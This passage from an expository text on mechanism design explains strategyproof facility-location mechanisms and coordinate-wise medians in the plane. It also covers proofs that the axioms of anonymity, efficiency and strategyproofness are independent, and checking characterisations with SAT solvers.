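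When the other agents' reports are fixed, an agent can bring about any point in its option set, so strategyproofness means that the outcome is always a point of that set nearest to its report. If some report a had two nearest points, c and d, then moving the report slightly from a toward c would make c the only nearest point, and moving it slightly toward d would make d the only one. The outcome would then jump from c to d near a, which a continuous mechanism does not allow. So every report has exactly one nearest point in the option set. By a theorem of Bunt and Motzkin, a closed set with this property is convex.

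The outcome is therefore the *projection* of the agent's report onto a convex set. This is the report itself if it lies in the set, and otherwise the nearest point of the set. Projection is the planar counterpart of clamping a report to an interval.

In *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions*, Kim and Roush proved that every continuous, anonymous and strategyproof mechanism in the plane is a coordinate-wise generalised median for some pair of perpendicular axes. Each axis has n + 1 phantoms, some of which may be at plus or minus infinity.

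None of the three axioms explicitly requires continuity. In *Range convexity, continuity, and strategy-proofness of voting schemes* (1993), Peters, van der Stel and Storcken proved that a strategyproof mechanism in the plane is continuous if and only if its range, the set of all outcomes it can produce, is convex. The majority vote between two sites, for example, has a range of two points, so it is not continuous.

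One direction of this equivalence follows from the projection argument. As on a line, if a strategyproof mechanism can produce y, it also produces y when every agent reports y. Its range is therefore the set of outcomes it gives when all agents report the same point. This is the option set of the whole group treated as one agent, so it must be convex if the mechanism is continuous. The other direction is harder, and the characterisation relies on it. An efficient mechanism is unanimous, so its range is the whole plane, which is convex. The mechanism is therefore continuous, and the theorem of Kim and Roush applies.

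Unanimity also forces one phantom on each axis to minus infinity and another to plus infinity, as it does on a line. The two cancel out, leaving n − 1 phantoms on each axis.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, set the three results for an odd number of agents side by side:

| Condition added to anonymity and strategyproofness | Phantoms on each axis |
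|---|---|
| Continuity | n + 1 |
| Unanimity | n − 1 |
| Pareto efficiency | None |

On a line, unanimity and efficiency leave the same mechanisms. The table shows that in the plane they do not.

### Why efficiency excludes phantoms

Suppose three agents are at (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). The mechanism has two phantoms on the first axis, both at 0, and takes the ordinary median on the second. The votes on the first axis are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the outcome is (1, 1). This outcome is not Pareto efficient, although the same phantoms would give an efficient mechanism in one dimension. The agents lie on a diagonal line that does not pass through (1, 1). Moving the outcome to (1.5, 0.5), which is on that line, reduces the distance from 1 to 0.71 for the first two agents and from 2.24 to 2.12 for the third.

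The earlier count shows that every placement of phantoms fails in the same way. Suppose that all reports lie in a rectangle whose range on each axis contains no phantoms. If k phantoms on the first axis are below the rectangle, the mechanism takes the r-th lowest report on that axis, where r = n − k. On the second axis it takes the s-th lowest report, for some fixed s.

Up to n − r agents can then be strictly to the right of the outcome, and up to n − s strictly above it. If these numbers add up to n or more, we can place every agent to the right of the outcome or above it. We put r agents directly above the outcome, s agents directly to its right, and any others diagonally between them. The outcome is then outside the convex hull. Applying this to each pair of directions, efficiency requires that

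- (n − r) + (n − s) < n, for right and above;
- (r − 1) + (s − 1) < n, for left and below;
- (n − r) + (s − 1) < n, for right and below;
- (r − 1) + (n − s) < n, for left and above.

The first two conditions together give r + s = n + 1, and the last two give r = s. Both ranks must therefore equal (n + 1)/2. In the example, r is 1 and s is 2, so the mechanism violates the first condition.

If n is even, (n + 1)/2 is not a whole number, so no mechanism in the plane satisfies all three axioms. If n is odd, the rank must be the same wherever the rectangle is. But the rank falls by one whenever the rectangle moves past a phantom from left to right, so no phantom can be at a finite position. The n − 1 phantoms are therefore at infinity, with (n − 1)/2 at each end, and they cancel out, leaving the ordinary coordinate-wise median. This completes the proof of the theorem.

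Bordes and colleagues prove the stronger result that, without assuming anonymity, every efficient and strategyproof mechanism for two agents in the plane is a dictatorship. Efficiency keeps the outcome on the segment between the two reports. From this they deduce that one agent's option set is the other's report alone, the whole plane, or a disc centred on the other's report. They rule out the disc, and in each of the other two cases one agent always gets its favourite location.

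### Where the axes come from

In some related models, the agents' preferences determine the axes. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, studied *separable* preferences, under which an agent's ranking of positions on one coordinate does not depend on the other coordinates. Two agents with the same favourite may still differ in how much they care about each coordinate. A unanimous and strategyproof mechanism must then decide each of these coordinates separately.

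Euclidean preferences look the same from every direction, so they cannot favour any axes. The axes have to come from the mechanism itself.

The two-agent case shows why the axes are at right angles. Bordes and colleagues describe an argument from Laffond's 1980 thesis. Suppose a mechanism is continuous, unanimous, anonymous and strategyproof, and that shifting both reports by the same vector shifts the outcome by that vector. Let K be agent 1's option set when agent 2 reports the origin. One can show that K is a cone, meaning it contains the whole ray from the origin through each of its points. If agent 2 reports p instead, agent 1's option set is K shifted by p.

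Anonymity requires the outcome to stay the same when the agents swap reports. This holds only if K is its own *dual cone*, the set of directions that form an angle of at most 90 degrees with every direction in K. In the plane, the dual of a cone with an opening angle of θ degrees has an opening angle of 180 − θ degrees, and the two angles are equal only when θ is 90. K is therefore a quarter-plane, and its two edges are the axes. If K is the upper right quarter-plane, the outcome is the higher of the two reports on each axis. Rotating K rotates the mechanism's axes.

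When three agents use a coordinate-wise median, each agent's option set is the set of points it can bring about, given the other two reports. If the first two agents report a and b, the third agent's option set is the rectangle with a and b at opposite corners and sides parallel to the axes.

In *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, Jia (2026) derives this rectangle for continuous, anonymous and strategyproof mechanisms that always choose a point reported by two of the three agents. Jia first shows that the third agent's option set lies inside the disc whose diameter is the segment from a to b. This disc contains every rectangle with a and b at opposite corners, whatever the rectangle's angle.

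The option set cannot be the whole disc. Suppose it were, and three agents reported (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). If we treat the agent at (0, 2) as the third, the outcome is the nearest point of the disc whose diameter joins the other two reports, which is (0, 1). If we treat the agent at (−1, 0) as the third, the outcome is about (−0.43, 0.38). An anonymous mechanism must give the same outcome in both cases. Rectangles pass this test if they all use the same axes. Whichever agent we treat as the third, the outcome is (0, 0) with the usual axes and (0, 1) with axes turned by 45 degrees.

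Jia proves that only rectangles can be option sets, and that they all share one pair of axes. The proof treats the option sets as intervals in a *median algebra*, an abstract structure in which every three points have a median. Jia credits ChatGPT with suggesting this structure.

### One mechanism for each direction of the axes

The three axioms fix the mechanism only up to rotation. For agents at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 3), the medians along the usual axes give (1, 0). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, positions along them are proportional to x + y and y − x. The agents' values are 0, 4 and 4 for x + y, and 0, −4 and 2 for y − x. The medians are 4 and 0, so the outcome is (2, 2).

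Both outcomes are efficient, since each lies on an edge of the triangle formed by the agents. But the choice between them matters to the agents:

| Agent | Distance to (1, 0) | Distance to (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 2.83 |
| (4, 0) | 3 | 2.83 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 |

Turning the axes by 90 degrees only swaps them, so there is one mechanism for each angle from 0 up to, but not including, 90 degrees. These mechanisms all choose the same location when the agents are on a straight line, because every pair of axes then gives the median along that line.

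The designer has to fix the axes before seeing the reports. Suppose the designer instead computes both outcomes and chooses the one with the smaller total distance to the reports. With honest reports, the totals are 7 for (1, 0) and about 7.07 for (2, 2), so the facility goes to (1, 0). If the agent at (1, 3) reports (1, 4), both candidates stay the same, but the totals become 8 and about 7.89. The facility then goes to (2, 2), so lying cuts the agent's distance from 3 to about 1.41.

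### Three or more dimensions

In three or more dimensions, no mechanism for two or more agents satisfies all three axioms. Kim and Roush had already found this for continuous mechanisms. According to Bordes and colleagues, Peters, van der Stel and Storcken showed in 1992 that efficiency and strategyproofness imply continuity, so it need not be assumed.

The impossibility also follows from the theorem for the plane. Suppose such a mechanism exists in three dimensions. If all the agents report points in one plane, the convex hull of those points lies in that plane, and so does the outcome. The mechanism therefore satisfies the three axioms within each plane, which is already impossible for an even number of agents.

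For an odd number of agents, the mechanism must be a coordinate-wise median in every plane, with a pair of axes for each plane. Each plane through the centre of a sphere is parallel to a plane that touches the sphere, so its axes give two perpendicular tangent lines at the point of contact. Because the mechanism is continuous, these lines turn continuously as the point moves over the sphere. We could then choose one direction along one of the lines at every point without any sudden jumps, which the hairy ball theorem rules out.

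A designer in three dimensions who wants anonymity and strategyproofness must therefore give up efficiency, and unanimity is a natural weaker substitute. Jia's main structural theorem, which Jia calls a *rigidity* theorem, covers this case. It holds for three or more agents in any finite number of dimensions, assuming anonymity, unanimity, strategyproofness and two further conditions.

- *Translation equivariance* means that if all reports shift by the same amount in the same direction, the outcome shifts with them.
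- *Bounded individual influence* means that when the other reports are fixed, no single agent can move the outcome arbitrarily far.

Jia proves that a mechanism satisfies all five conditions if and only if, for some fixed set of perpendicular axes, it chooses the report of a fixed rank between 2 and n − 1 on each axis. The rank can differ between axes. With five agents in three dimensions, for example, the mechanism could choose the second-lowest report on one axis, the median on another and the fourth-lowest on the third. With three agents, the only possible rank is 2, so each choice of axes allows only the coordinate-wise median.

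The two extra assumptions rule out some of the mechanisms that efficiency rules out in the plane. Translation equivariance excludes phantoms at finite positions. Jia's example is the median of five reports on a line and two phantoms at 0. Reports of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give 2. If every report falls by 3, the outcome should fall to −1, but it is 0. Bounded individual influence excludes choosing the lowest or the highest report, since one agent can move either of these as far as it likes.

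The proof reduces the number of agents by two at a time. If we fix the reports of all but two agents, there is exactly one point that is the outcome whenever either of those two reports it. For the median of five reports, this point is the median of the three fixed reports. As the fixed reports vary, these points define a mechanism for n − 2 agents. Jia shows that the option sets of this smaller mechanism are boxes that all have the same axes. The original mechanism uses those axes too, with each rank higher by one.

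Jia also extends the 1993 theorem, proving that in every finite dimension a strategyproof mechanism is continuous if and only if its range is convex. Unanimous and strategyproof mechanisms are therefore continuous, so the rigidity theorem needs no continuity assumption.

Translation equivariance is reasonable when no location is special in advance. It is less reasonable for a town that wants a default site, since a phantom is a simple way to provide one. Jia leaves open the characterisation without the two extra assumptions.

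Laffond's construction suggests why it is difficult. In the plane, the quarter-plane is the only cone that is its own dual, up to rotation. In three dimensions there are many others, including the circular cone whose sides slope at 45 degrees. Each gives a continuous, unanimous, anonymous and strategyproof mechanism for two agents. With the circular cone pointing upwards, reports of (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) lead to (1, 0, 1). If the second agent's report moves around a horizontal circle centred on the first, the outcome moves around with it at height 1. No horizontal direction is special, so the mechanism is not a median along any set of axes. It falls outside Jia's theorem because it has only two agents and because either of them can move the outcome arbitrarily far.

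## Showing that no axiom can be dropped

The theorems for the line and the plane list the mechanisms that satisfy all three axioms, but they do not show whether all three are necessary. For example, if anonymity and Pareto efficiency together implied strategyproofness, the theorems would stay true without the strategyproofness axiom, and a town that adopted any anonymous and efficient mechanism would also get honest reports.

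An axiom is *independent* of the others if some mechanism violates it but satisfies all the others. Logicians use the same test. *Independence of an axiom system*, in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, describes the classical method of constructing an interpretation in which one axiom is false and all the others are true. A set of axioms is minimal when each is independent of the rest.

A theorem remains true if one of its axioms is redundant. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* describes independence as convenient but not indispensable, and adds that independence proofs help people understand a theory. For location mechanisms, these proofs show what each axiom rules out.

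### The procedure

The proof that no axiom can be dropped must use the same space, preferences and number of agents as the theorem. For each axiom, the proof requires a *witness*, which is a mechanism that violates that axiom and satisfies the other two. Verifying all three properties of each witness takes nine checks.

Six of these checks need a general argument, because a mechanism satisfies an axiom only if it does so for every list of reports. The other three each need only one counterexample.

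The theorem offers a shortcut for those three, since any mechanism that satisfies two of the axioms and is missing from the theorem's list must violate the third. An explicit violation is still worth finding because the search tests the theorem, which would be wrong if a mechanism missing from the list satisfied all three axioms.

These witnesses are enough for the two theorems:

| Axiom violated | On a line | In the plane, odd number of agents |
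|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Dictator | Dictator |
| Pareto efficiency | Constant | Coordinate-wise minimum |
| Strategyproofness | Average | Geometric median |

### Witnesses on a line

Under a dictatorship the outcome is always agent 1's report. This is efficient, because any other outcome is worse for agent 1. It is strategyproof, because agent 1 gets its favourite location by reporting truthfully and no other agent can affect the outcome. With at least two agents it is not anonymous, because the outcome changes when agent 1 swaps reports with an agent who reported a different location. None of this depends on the space, so in the plane a dictatorship is also efficient and strategyproof but not anonymous.

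Anonymity rules out not only dictatorships but also milder violations, such as a median that counts one agent twice. Jia uses this median for four agents, which gives five votes. Suppose agent 1 lives at 10 and the others live at 20, 30 and 40. The votes are 10, 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the bus stop goes at 20. If agent 1 swaps reports with the agent at 40, the votes are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 40, and the stop goes at 30. The mechanism is strategyproof because agent 1 cannot pull the median towards its home by moving both of its votes. It is efficient because the median lies between the lowest and the highest report. If the number of agents is odd, the designer can add one phantom to avoid a tie.

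A constant mechanism, which has all its phantoms at the same place, is anonymous and strategyproof because it ignores the reports. The earlier example with every phantom at 0.5 shows that it is inefficient.

A less obvious example also shows that efficiency cannot be dropped. The mechanism puts the stop at the median of three reports, or at 10 if the median is below 10. This is one of Moulin's medians with four phantoms, two at 10 and two at 100, so it is anonymous and strategyproof. It is inefficient only when all three agents report places below 10. Examples like this show more clearly than the constant mechanism where an axiom starts to matter. Thomson, in *The Young Person's Guide to Writing Economic Theory*, recommends showing objects that only just satisfy a definition and others that only just fail it, because proofs rely mostly on these.

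The average shows that strategyproofness cannot be dropped. It is anonymous and, on a line, efficient, but agents can manipulate it, as we saw in the bus stop example.

### Witnesses in the plane

The median that counts one agent twice is not Pareto efficient in the plane when the number of agents is odd. Suppose there are five agents and agent 1's report counts twice. Each axis then has six votes, so the designer has to break ties, say by taking the third lowest vote. If agents 1 and 2 are at (1, 0) and the other three are at (0, 1), three votes on each axis are 0 and the outcome is (0, 0). Every agent would be better off with (0.5, 0.5).

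Counting agent 1 three times solves the problem by giving seven votes. At most three votes can be strictly to the right of the median and at most three strictly above it, so the previous section's argument that the outcome lies in the convex hull still applies. With three agents this method produces nothing new, because when the total number of votes is odd, either one agent has a majority and is a dictator, or any two agents have a majority and the mechanism is the ordinary coordinate-wise median.

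The coordinate-wise minimum, which takes the lowest report on each axis, shows that efficiency cannot be dropped. It is anonymous, and it is strategyproof because it is a generalised median on each axis, but it is not efficient. If three agents are at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), it places the facility at (0, 0), which is 2, 2 and 1.41 away from them. Moving the facility to (1, 1) reduces these distances to 1.41, 1.41 and 0. A constant rule would also show this, but the coordinate-wise minimum is unanimous, which matters when we compare efficiency with weaker axioms.

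The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to the reports. It is unique when the number of agents is odd. It is anonymous because the total does not depend on the order of the reports. It is efficient because a point nearer to one agent and no further from any other would have a smaller total.

The geometric median is not strategyproof. Suppose three agents are at (−√3, 0), (√3, 0) and (3, 3). If all angles of a triangle are below 120 degrees, its geometric median is the point from which the three corners lie in directions 120 degrees apart. Here that point is (1.6, 0.2), which is 3.13 from the third agent. If the third agent instead reports (1.2, 0.6), the reported triangle has an angle of exactly 120 degrees at that point. When an angle is 120 degrees or more, the geometric median is that corner, so the facility goes to (1.2, 0.6), which is only 3.00 from the agent's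 real location.

The third agent gains from this lie because the geometric median does not choose the point of the agent's option set that is nearest to it. With the first two reports fixed, the third agent can bring about any point from which the directions to the other two agents differ by at least 120 degrees. These points form a lens between the two agents, and its upper edge is an arc of the circle with centre (0, −1) and radius 2. A strategyproof mechanism would choose the point of the lens nearest to the third agent, which lies on the line from (3, 3) to the centre (0, −1). The agent is 5 from the centre, so this point is 5 − 2 = 3 away. The geometric median instead lies where the arc crosses the line from (3, 3) to (0, −3). When the outcome is on the arc between the other two agents and the third agent is outside the lens, these two lines coincide only if the third agent is equally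 far from the other two, and otherwise it can gain by lying.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers note that the geometric median stays where it is when a report moves directly away from it, or directly towards it but not past it. A report of (2, 3) therefore has the same effect as (1.2, 0.6), since both lie on one ray from the new site. This means the agent can use a lie that doesn't look odd, shifting its report only one unit to the left.

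The same construction works for any larger odd number of agents if equal numbers are at the first two places. The arc becomes flatter, but its centre still differs from the point that replaces (0, −3).

The average also shows that strategyproofness cannot be dropped in the plane. For the same three agents it is (1, 1), and the third agent can move it to its own location by reporting (9, 9). *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes that a single voter can move the average as far as it likes, while no colluding minority can do this to the geometric median. However, the geometric median is not even approximately strategyproof in general. Any violation of strategyproofness, slight or severe, is enough to prove independence, but a town choosing a mechanism would care how severe it is.

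### The number of agents in Walsh's examples

Walsh uses agents at (0, 0), (0, 2), (12, 0) and (12, 2) to show that the geometric median is not strategyproof. The geometric median is (6, 1). If the agent at (12, 0) reports (12, 2), two of the four reports coincide there, so the facility moves to (12, 2). The agent's distance from the facility falls from about 6.08 to 2.

This gain is large, but the example has four agents and the characterisation holds only for odd numbers, so the example alone does not rule out that the geometric median is strategyproof whenever the number of agents is odd. The example is relevant to the impossibility theorem for even numbers. An impossibility is minimal if each pair of axioms is compatible, and for anonymity and efficiency it is enough that the geometric median, with a fixed way of breaking ties, satisfies both.

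Two of Walsh's other examples cover the odd case. One, from the list that supports the claim of minimality, shows that strategyproofness cannot be dropped. It puts the facility at the agent with the smallest x-coordinate and breaks ties by the smallest y-coordinate. This is efficient because the chosen agent gets its favourite location. Suppose the agents are at (0, 0), (1, 5) and (3, 2). The facility goes to (0, 0), about 5.10 away from the agent at (1, 5). If that agent reports (−1, 5) instead, the facility moves there, only 2 away from its true location. Adding agents on the right does not change this, so the same misreport works for any number of agents from two upwards. The example needs the second dimension, because on a line the same mechanism chooses the lowest report, which is strategyproof.

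The other example is the centre of the smallest circle that encloses all the reports. If two agents are at (0, 0) and one is at (0, 1), the centre is (0, 0.5). The agent at (0, 1) can move the centre to its own location by reporting (0, 2).

### Counting every mechanism in a small case

With three agents and two sites, 0 and 1, we can check that the axioms are independent by listing all 256 mechanisms. The totals are in the first section and are easy to derive.

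An anonymous mechanism's outcome depends only on how many agents report 1. That number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and there are two possible outcomes for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 anonymous mechanisms.

Efficiency fixes the outcome when all agents agree. On the other six lists of reports the agents disagree, so switching sites always makes some agent worse off, and either choice is efficient. This leaves 2⁶ = 64 efficient mechanisms.

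There are 20 strategyproof mechanisms, those in which an agent's switch from 0 to 1 never changes the outcome from 1 to 0:

| The outcome is 1 when | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Always, or never | 2 |
| One particular agent reports 1 | 3 |
| At least one of a particular pair does | 3 |
| Both members of a particular pair do | 3 |
| A particular agent does, or both of the others do | 3 |
| A particular agent does, and at least one of the others does | 3 |
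| At least one agent does, at least two do, or all three do | 3 |

Five mechanisms are both anonymous and strategyproof, namely the 2 in the first row and the 3 in the last. Eighteen are both efficient and strategyproof, since only the 2 in the first row are inefficient. Four are both anonymous and efficient, because these axioms fix the outcome when none or all of the agents report 1 but leave it open when one or two do. Only the 3 in the last row satisfy all three axioms.

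Subtracting these 3 mechanisms from each pair's total gives the complete list of witnesses:

- For anonymity there are 15, including the three dictators.
- For efficiency there are 2, which always choose 0 or always choose 1.
- For strategyproofness there is 1. It follows the agents when they agree and otherwise chooses the site that only one agent reported.

Under this last mechanism, an agent in the majority can gain by reporting the other site. If two agents report 0 and one reports 1, the outcome is 1. If one of the first two reports 1 instead, the outcome is 0, which that agent prefers. Rounding the average to the nearer site gives the majority's choice, which is strategyproof, so it would not show that strategyproofness is needed.

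### Independence depends on size

The first section noted that anonymity and efficiency together imply strategyproofness when there are two agents and two sites, but efficiency alone is enough. Of the 16 mechanisms, 4 are efficient, and all 4 are strategyproof. The agents disagree in only two lists of reports, and whichever site an efficient mechanism picks there, neither agent can gain by changing their report to match the other's.

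With n agents and two sites, 2ⁿ⁻¹ mechanisms are anonymous and efficient, and n of these are also strategyproof. Strategyproofness therefore excludes none of the mechanisms for two agents, but it reduces the number from 4 to 3 for three agents and from 8 to 4 for four. It does exclude mechanisms for two agents when there is a third site. With sites at 0, 50 and 100, 12 mechanisms are anonymous and efficient, and 3 of these are strategyproof. One of the excluded mechanisms selects 0 when the reports are 0 and 50, and 50 when they are 0 and 100. If the other agent reports 0, an agent at 50 can then get its favourite site by reporting 100.

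A proof of independence for one size therefore does not establish independence for other sizes. Axioms that usually differ greatly can also be equivalent in small cases. Endriss and Schmidtlein note that with two voters and two alternatives, the same voting rules satisfy Pareto efficiency and Condorcet consistency, which requires a rule to elect any alternative that beats all the others in majority votes.

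Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, gives a recent example in which the relevant size is the number of assets. An automated market maker is a program that prices trades by a formula, and Feys asks how the people who supply its assets could choose the formula together. For one family of formulas with three or more assets, no rule satisfies both a list of fairness axioms and strategyproofness. One of the fairness axioms requires the exchange rate between two assets to depend only on what people want for those two. With two assets, this axiom excludes nothing, and the rules that satisfy the whole list exist and are generalised medians. An appendix covers the logical independence of the paper's axioms.

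### How much each axiom excludes

Independence is a yes-or-no property, but Endriss and Schmidtlein propose two ways to measure how much an axiom rules out. The *strength* of an axiom is the share of all mechanisms that it excludes. Its *contribution* to a theorem is the share of all mechanisms that it excludes and earlier axioms don't, averaged over every order in which the axioms could be imposed. They take this formula from the Shapley value, a method in game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

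For three agents and two sites, the axioms exclude 253 of the 256 mechanisms between them. Anonymity excludes 240 if we impose it first, 60 if we impose it after efficiency, and 15 if we impose it after strategyproofness or after both. Two of the six orders begin with anonymity, one places it second after efficiency, and the other three give 15. The average is (240 + 240 + 60 + 15 + 15 + 15) / 6 = 97.5. The table gives the numbers of excluded mechanisms for all three axioms, and for the case of two agents:

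| Axiom | Three agents: alone | Added last | Average | Two agents: alone | Added last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | 240 | 15 | 97.5 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Pareto efficiency | 192 | 2 | 67 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Strategyproofness | 236 | 1 | 88.5 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

For three agents, the strengths are 0.94, 0.75 and 0.92. Anonymity accounts for about 39% of the 253 exclusions, strategyproofness for 35% and efficiency for 26%.

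These averages divide the exclusions among the axioms, but they don't test independence. With two agents, strategyproofness is redundant, yet it gets credit for 4 of the 14 exclusions, the same as anonymity. It gets this credit from the orders in which it is added before efficiency. An axiom is independent exactly when its number in the "added last" column is above zero.

The averages also don't measure how important an axiom is, because they count each of the 256 mechanisms equally, including ones that nobody would propose. Strategyproofness excludes just one of the mechanisms that satisfy the other two axioms, but on a continuous line it is the axiom that separates the medians from the average and countless other rules.

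The ranking also changes with the number of agents, as efficiency contributes most with two agents and least with three. Endriss and Schmidtlein found a similar reversal when they compared Condorcet consistency with neutrality, which requires a rule to treat all alternatives alike. For an odd number of voters, Condorcet consistency is the stronger axiom with three alternatives, but neutrality is stronger with four.

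Both measures work only for a finite number of mechanisms, so they do not apply to the theorems for the line and the plane. Endriss and Schmidtlein leave open whether a meaningful notion of strength exists for infinite cases. A designer could approximate a street by a finite set of addresses, but the figures would then depend on how finely the designer divided it.

### Minimal does not mean weakest

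An axiom that cannot be dropped may still be replaceable with a weaker one. Endriss and Schmidtlein favour weak axioms because anyone who accepts an axiom must also accept its weaker versions, and because a theorem that assumes less is more surprising.

On a line, none of the three axioms can be dropped, but efficiency can be weakened to unanimity without admitting any more mechanisms. For example, with two agents and sites at 0, 50 and 100, there are 19,683 mechanisms, of which 729 are unanimous and 144 are efficient. Requiring anonymity and strategyproofness as well leaves the same 3 mechanisms in both cases.

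Endriss and Schmidtlein also measure this with the *degree of complementarity*, the combined strength of the axioms divided by the sum of their separate strengths. It is higher when the axioms overlap less. They prove that it always rises when a weaker axiom replaces a stronger one and the result stays the same. In the example, replacing efficiency with unanimity raises it from 0.338 to 0.342. The increase is small because each of these axioms alone excludes more than 96% of the mechanisms.

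In the plane, unanimity cannot replace efficiency, because it also admits the coordinate-wise medians with n − 1 phantoms on each axis, such as the coordinate-wise minimum. The change is larger when the number of agents is even, because no mechanism satisfies the axioms with efficiency, but a family of mechanisms satisfies them with unanimity. For example, with four agents, the mechanism can choose the second-lowest report on each axis.

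The characterisation still holds in the plane under a smaller weakening of efficiency, which rules out an outcome only if every agent would prefer the same alternative. In the earlier proof that efficient sites lie in the convex hull, the alternative to a site outside the hull is strictly closer to every agent, so both versions of efficiency exclude the same sites.

Anonymity can also be weakened to nondictatorship, which requires only that no single voter always decides. Endriss and Schmidtlein describe it as a very weak form of equal treatment. It cannot replace anonymity in the characterisation for the plane, because with five agents it also allows the coordinate-wise median that counts one agent three times. With four agents, replacing anonymity with nondictatorship removes the impossibility. The coordinate-wise median that counts one agent twice has five votes on each axis, and it is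 efficient and strategyproof by the same count as before. A committee of four that can justify giving its chair a second vote could keep efficiency and strategyproofness.

### Logical and conceptual independence

Thomson's 2001 guide to the axiomatic method discusses conceptual independence alongside logical independence. Logical independence concerns which mechanisms satisfy the axioms, while conceptual independence concerns whether each axiom expresses a distinct idea. Axioms can be logically independent without being conceptually independent.

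The list "unanimity, efficiency" is redundant because efficiency implies unanimity. Replacing efficiency with the axiom "if the mechanism is unanimous, then it is efficient" makes the list logically independent. A constant mechanism violates unanimity and so satisfies the conditional axiom trivially. In the plane, the coordinate-wise minimum violates the conditional axiom because it is unanimous but not efficient. The conditional axiom is hard to justify on its own, and together with unanimity it is equivalent to efficiency, so the rewording removes the redundancy without adding or clarifying anything.

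The opposite trick is to bundle two axioms into one. If "fair efficiency" were defined as anonymity plus efficiency, the theorem would have two axioms, fair efficiency and strategyproofness, instead of three. A dictator and the average would show that these two axioms are independent on a line. The theorem would look more economical but be equivalent to the original.

Philosophers of science have met the same problem. Gemes's *Content & Watkins' Account of Natural Axiomatizations* lists conditions that John Watkins proposed in 1984 for a natural set of axioms. The first is logical independence. Another rules out any axiom with a proper part that is itself a theorem of the set, which excludes bundles such as "fair efficiency". Such formal conditions exclude some artificial axioms, but they don't show whether an axiom is worth defending. To judge that, a reader has to restate each axiom in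 ordinary words and see whether a separate reason supports it. Anonymity, efficiency and strategyproofness pass this test easily, since they concern equal treatment, waste and honesty.

### Errors to look for

Changing the number of agents is the easiest mistake to make, and several others are nearly as common.

A mechanism used to show that an axiom is needed may fall outside the class that the theorem covers. The majority vote between the two ends of a street is anonymous, strategyproof and inefficient, but it uses more than the agents' favourite places. It therefore cannot show that efficiency is needed in a theorem about peak-only mechanisms, though a constant mechanism can. The theorems also cover only deterministic mechanisms. *Strategyproof Facility Location for Three Agents on a Circle* (2019) studies a lottery that places the facility at one of three agents' locations, with probability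 proportional to the distance between the other two. The paper proves that in any metric space, no agent can lower its expected distance by lying. The lottery is also anonymous, and every possible result is efficient because it is some agent's favourite, yet the lottery is not a coordinate-wise median. This does not refute the theorem for the plane, but it shows that the restriction to deterministic mechanisms excludes some mechanisms, just as an axiom does.

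A mechanism that shows an axiom is needed for one class of preferences may also fail to show it for another. The mechanism that picks whichever of two sites is nearer to one agent's report is not strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences, so it cannot show that Moulin's theorem needs efficiency. In his guide to writing, Thomson warns that readers who see only symmetric drawings of single-peaked preferences often think symmetry is part of the definition, and he recommends pointing out that most such preferences are not symmetric.

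A mechanism used to show that an axiom is needed must satisfy all the other axioms at once, so comparing the axioms two at a time is not enough either. On a line, a constant mechanism is strategyproof but not efficient, and the mechanism that returns the common report if there is one and 0 otherwise is unanimous but not efficient. But every mechanism on a line that is both strategyproof and unanimous is efficient, so efficiency is not independent of the two together.

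## Checking a characterisation by computer

With three agents and two sites, a computer can list all 256 mechanisms and check each one against the axioms. A third site raises the number of profiles (lists of reports) from 8 to 27 and the number of mechanisms to 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. A satisfiability (SAT) solver can search a set this large without listing it. Such a program determines whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

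### Writing the axioms as clauses

Suppose three agents choose between sites at 0, 50 and 100. For each profile R and site x, let the variable v(R, x) be true if the mechanism chooses x at R. The 27 profiles and 3 sites give 81 variables. The input to a SAT solver is a set of *clauses*, each made of variables or their negations joined by "or". All the clauses must hold at once.

| Requirement | Clauses | Number |
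|---|---|---|
| At least one site | v(R, 0) or v(R, 50) or v(R, 100) | 27 |
| At most one site | not v(R, x) or not v(R, y), for x ≠ y | 81 |
| Anonymity | not v(R, x) or v(R′, x), where R′ is R with the reports of agents 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, swapped | 108 |
| Pareto efficiency | not v(R, x), for x outside the range of the reports | 18 |
| Strategyproofness | not v(R, y) or not v(R′, x), where one agent can turn R into R′ by lying and may prefer x to y | 351 |

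For example, when the reports are 0, 0 and 50, efficiency gives the clause "not v((0, 0, 50), 100)". One of the strategyproofness clauses is "not v((0, 0, 50), 0) or not v((0, 0, 100), 50)", which stops the agent at 50 from moving the outcome from 0 to 50 by reporting 100. An agent at 50 may prefer 0 to 100 or 100 to 0, so there are clauses for both cases. A script that goes through every possible lie writes 540 strategyproofness clauses, of which 351 are distinct.

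Exactly six assignments satisfy all 585 clauses, one for each way to place two phantoms on three sites, which confirms Moulin's theorem for this case.

### Questions for the solver

To test a claimed characterisation, we add one clause for each mechanism on the list, requiring the outcome to differ from that mechanism's in at least one profile. With all six medians excluded, the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, so the list is complete for three agents and three sites. If the list had contained only the minimum, the median and the maximum, the solver would have returned a mechanism with a phantom at 50.

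To show that efficiency is independent, we remove its 18 clauses and add one clause requiring at least one of the 18 forbidden outcomes to occur. There are nine solutions, all anonymous, strategyproof and inefficient. For strategyproofness, a violation involves two profiles, so we introduce a new variable for each of the 351 forbidden pairs, add clauses that allow it to be true only if both outcomes in the pair occur, and require at least one of the new variables to be true.

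The same technique can detect the last error in the previous section. A formula that requires unanimity, strategyproofness and a violation of efficiency is unsatisfiable, so efficiency is not independent of the other two.

An answer of "unsatisfiable" is more useful with a reason. A *minimal unsatisfiable set* is a contradictory set of clauses that stops being contradictory if we remove any one of them. Suppose we propose rounding the average to the nearest site and add clauses that fix its outcome in every profile. Three clauses are enough for a contradiction:

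- Reports of 0, 0 and 50 lead to 0.
- Reports of 0, 0 and 100 lead to 50.
- These two outcomes cannot both occur, because the agent at 50 would report 100.

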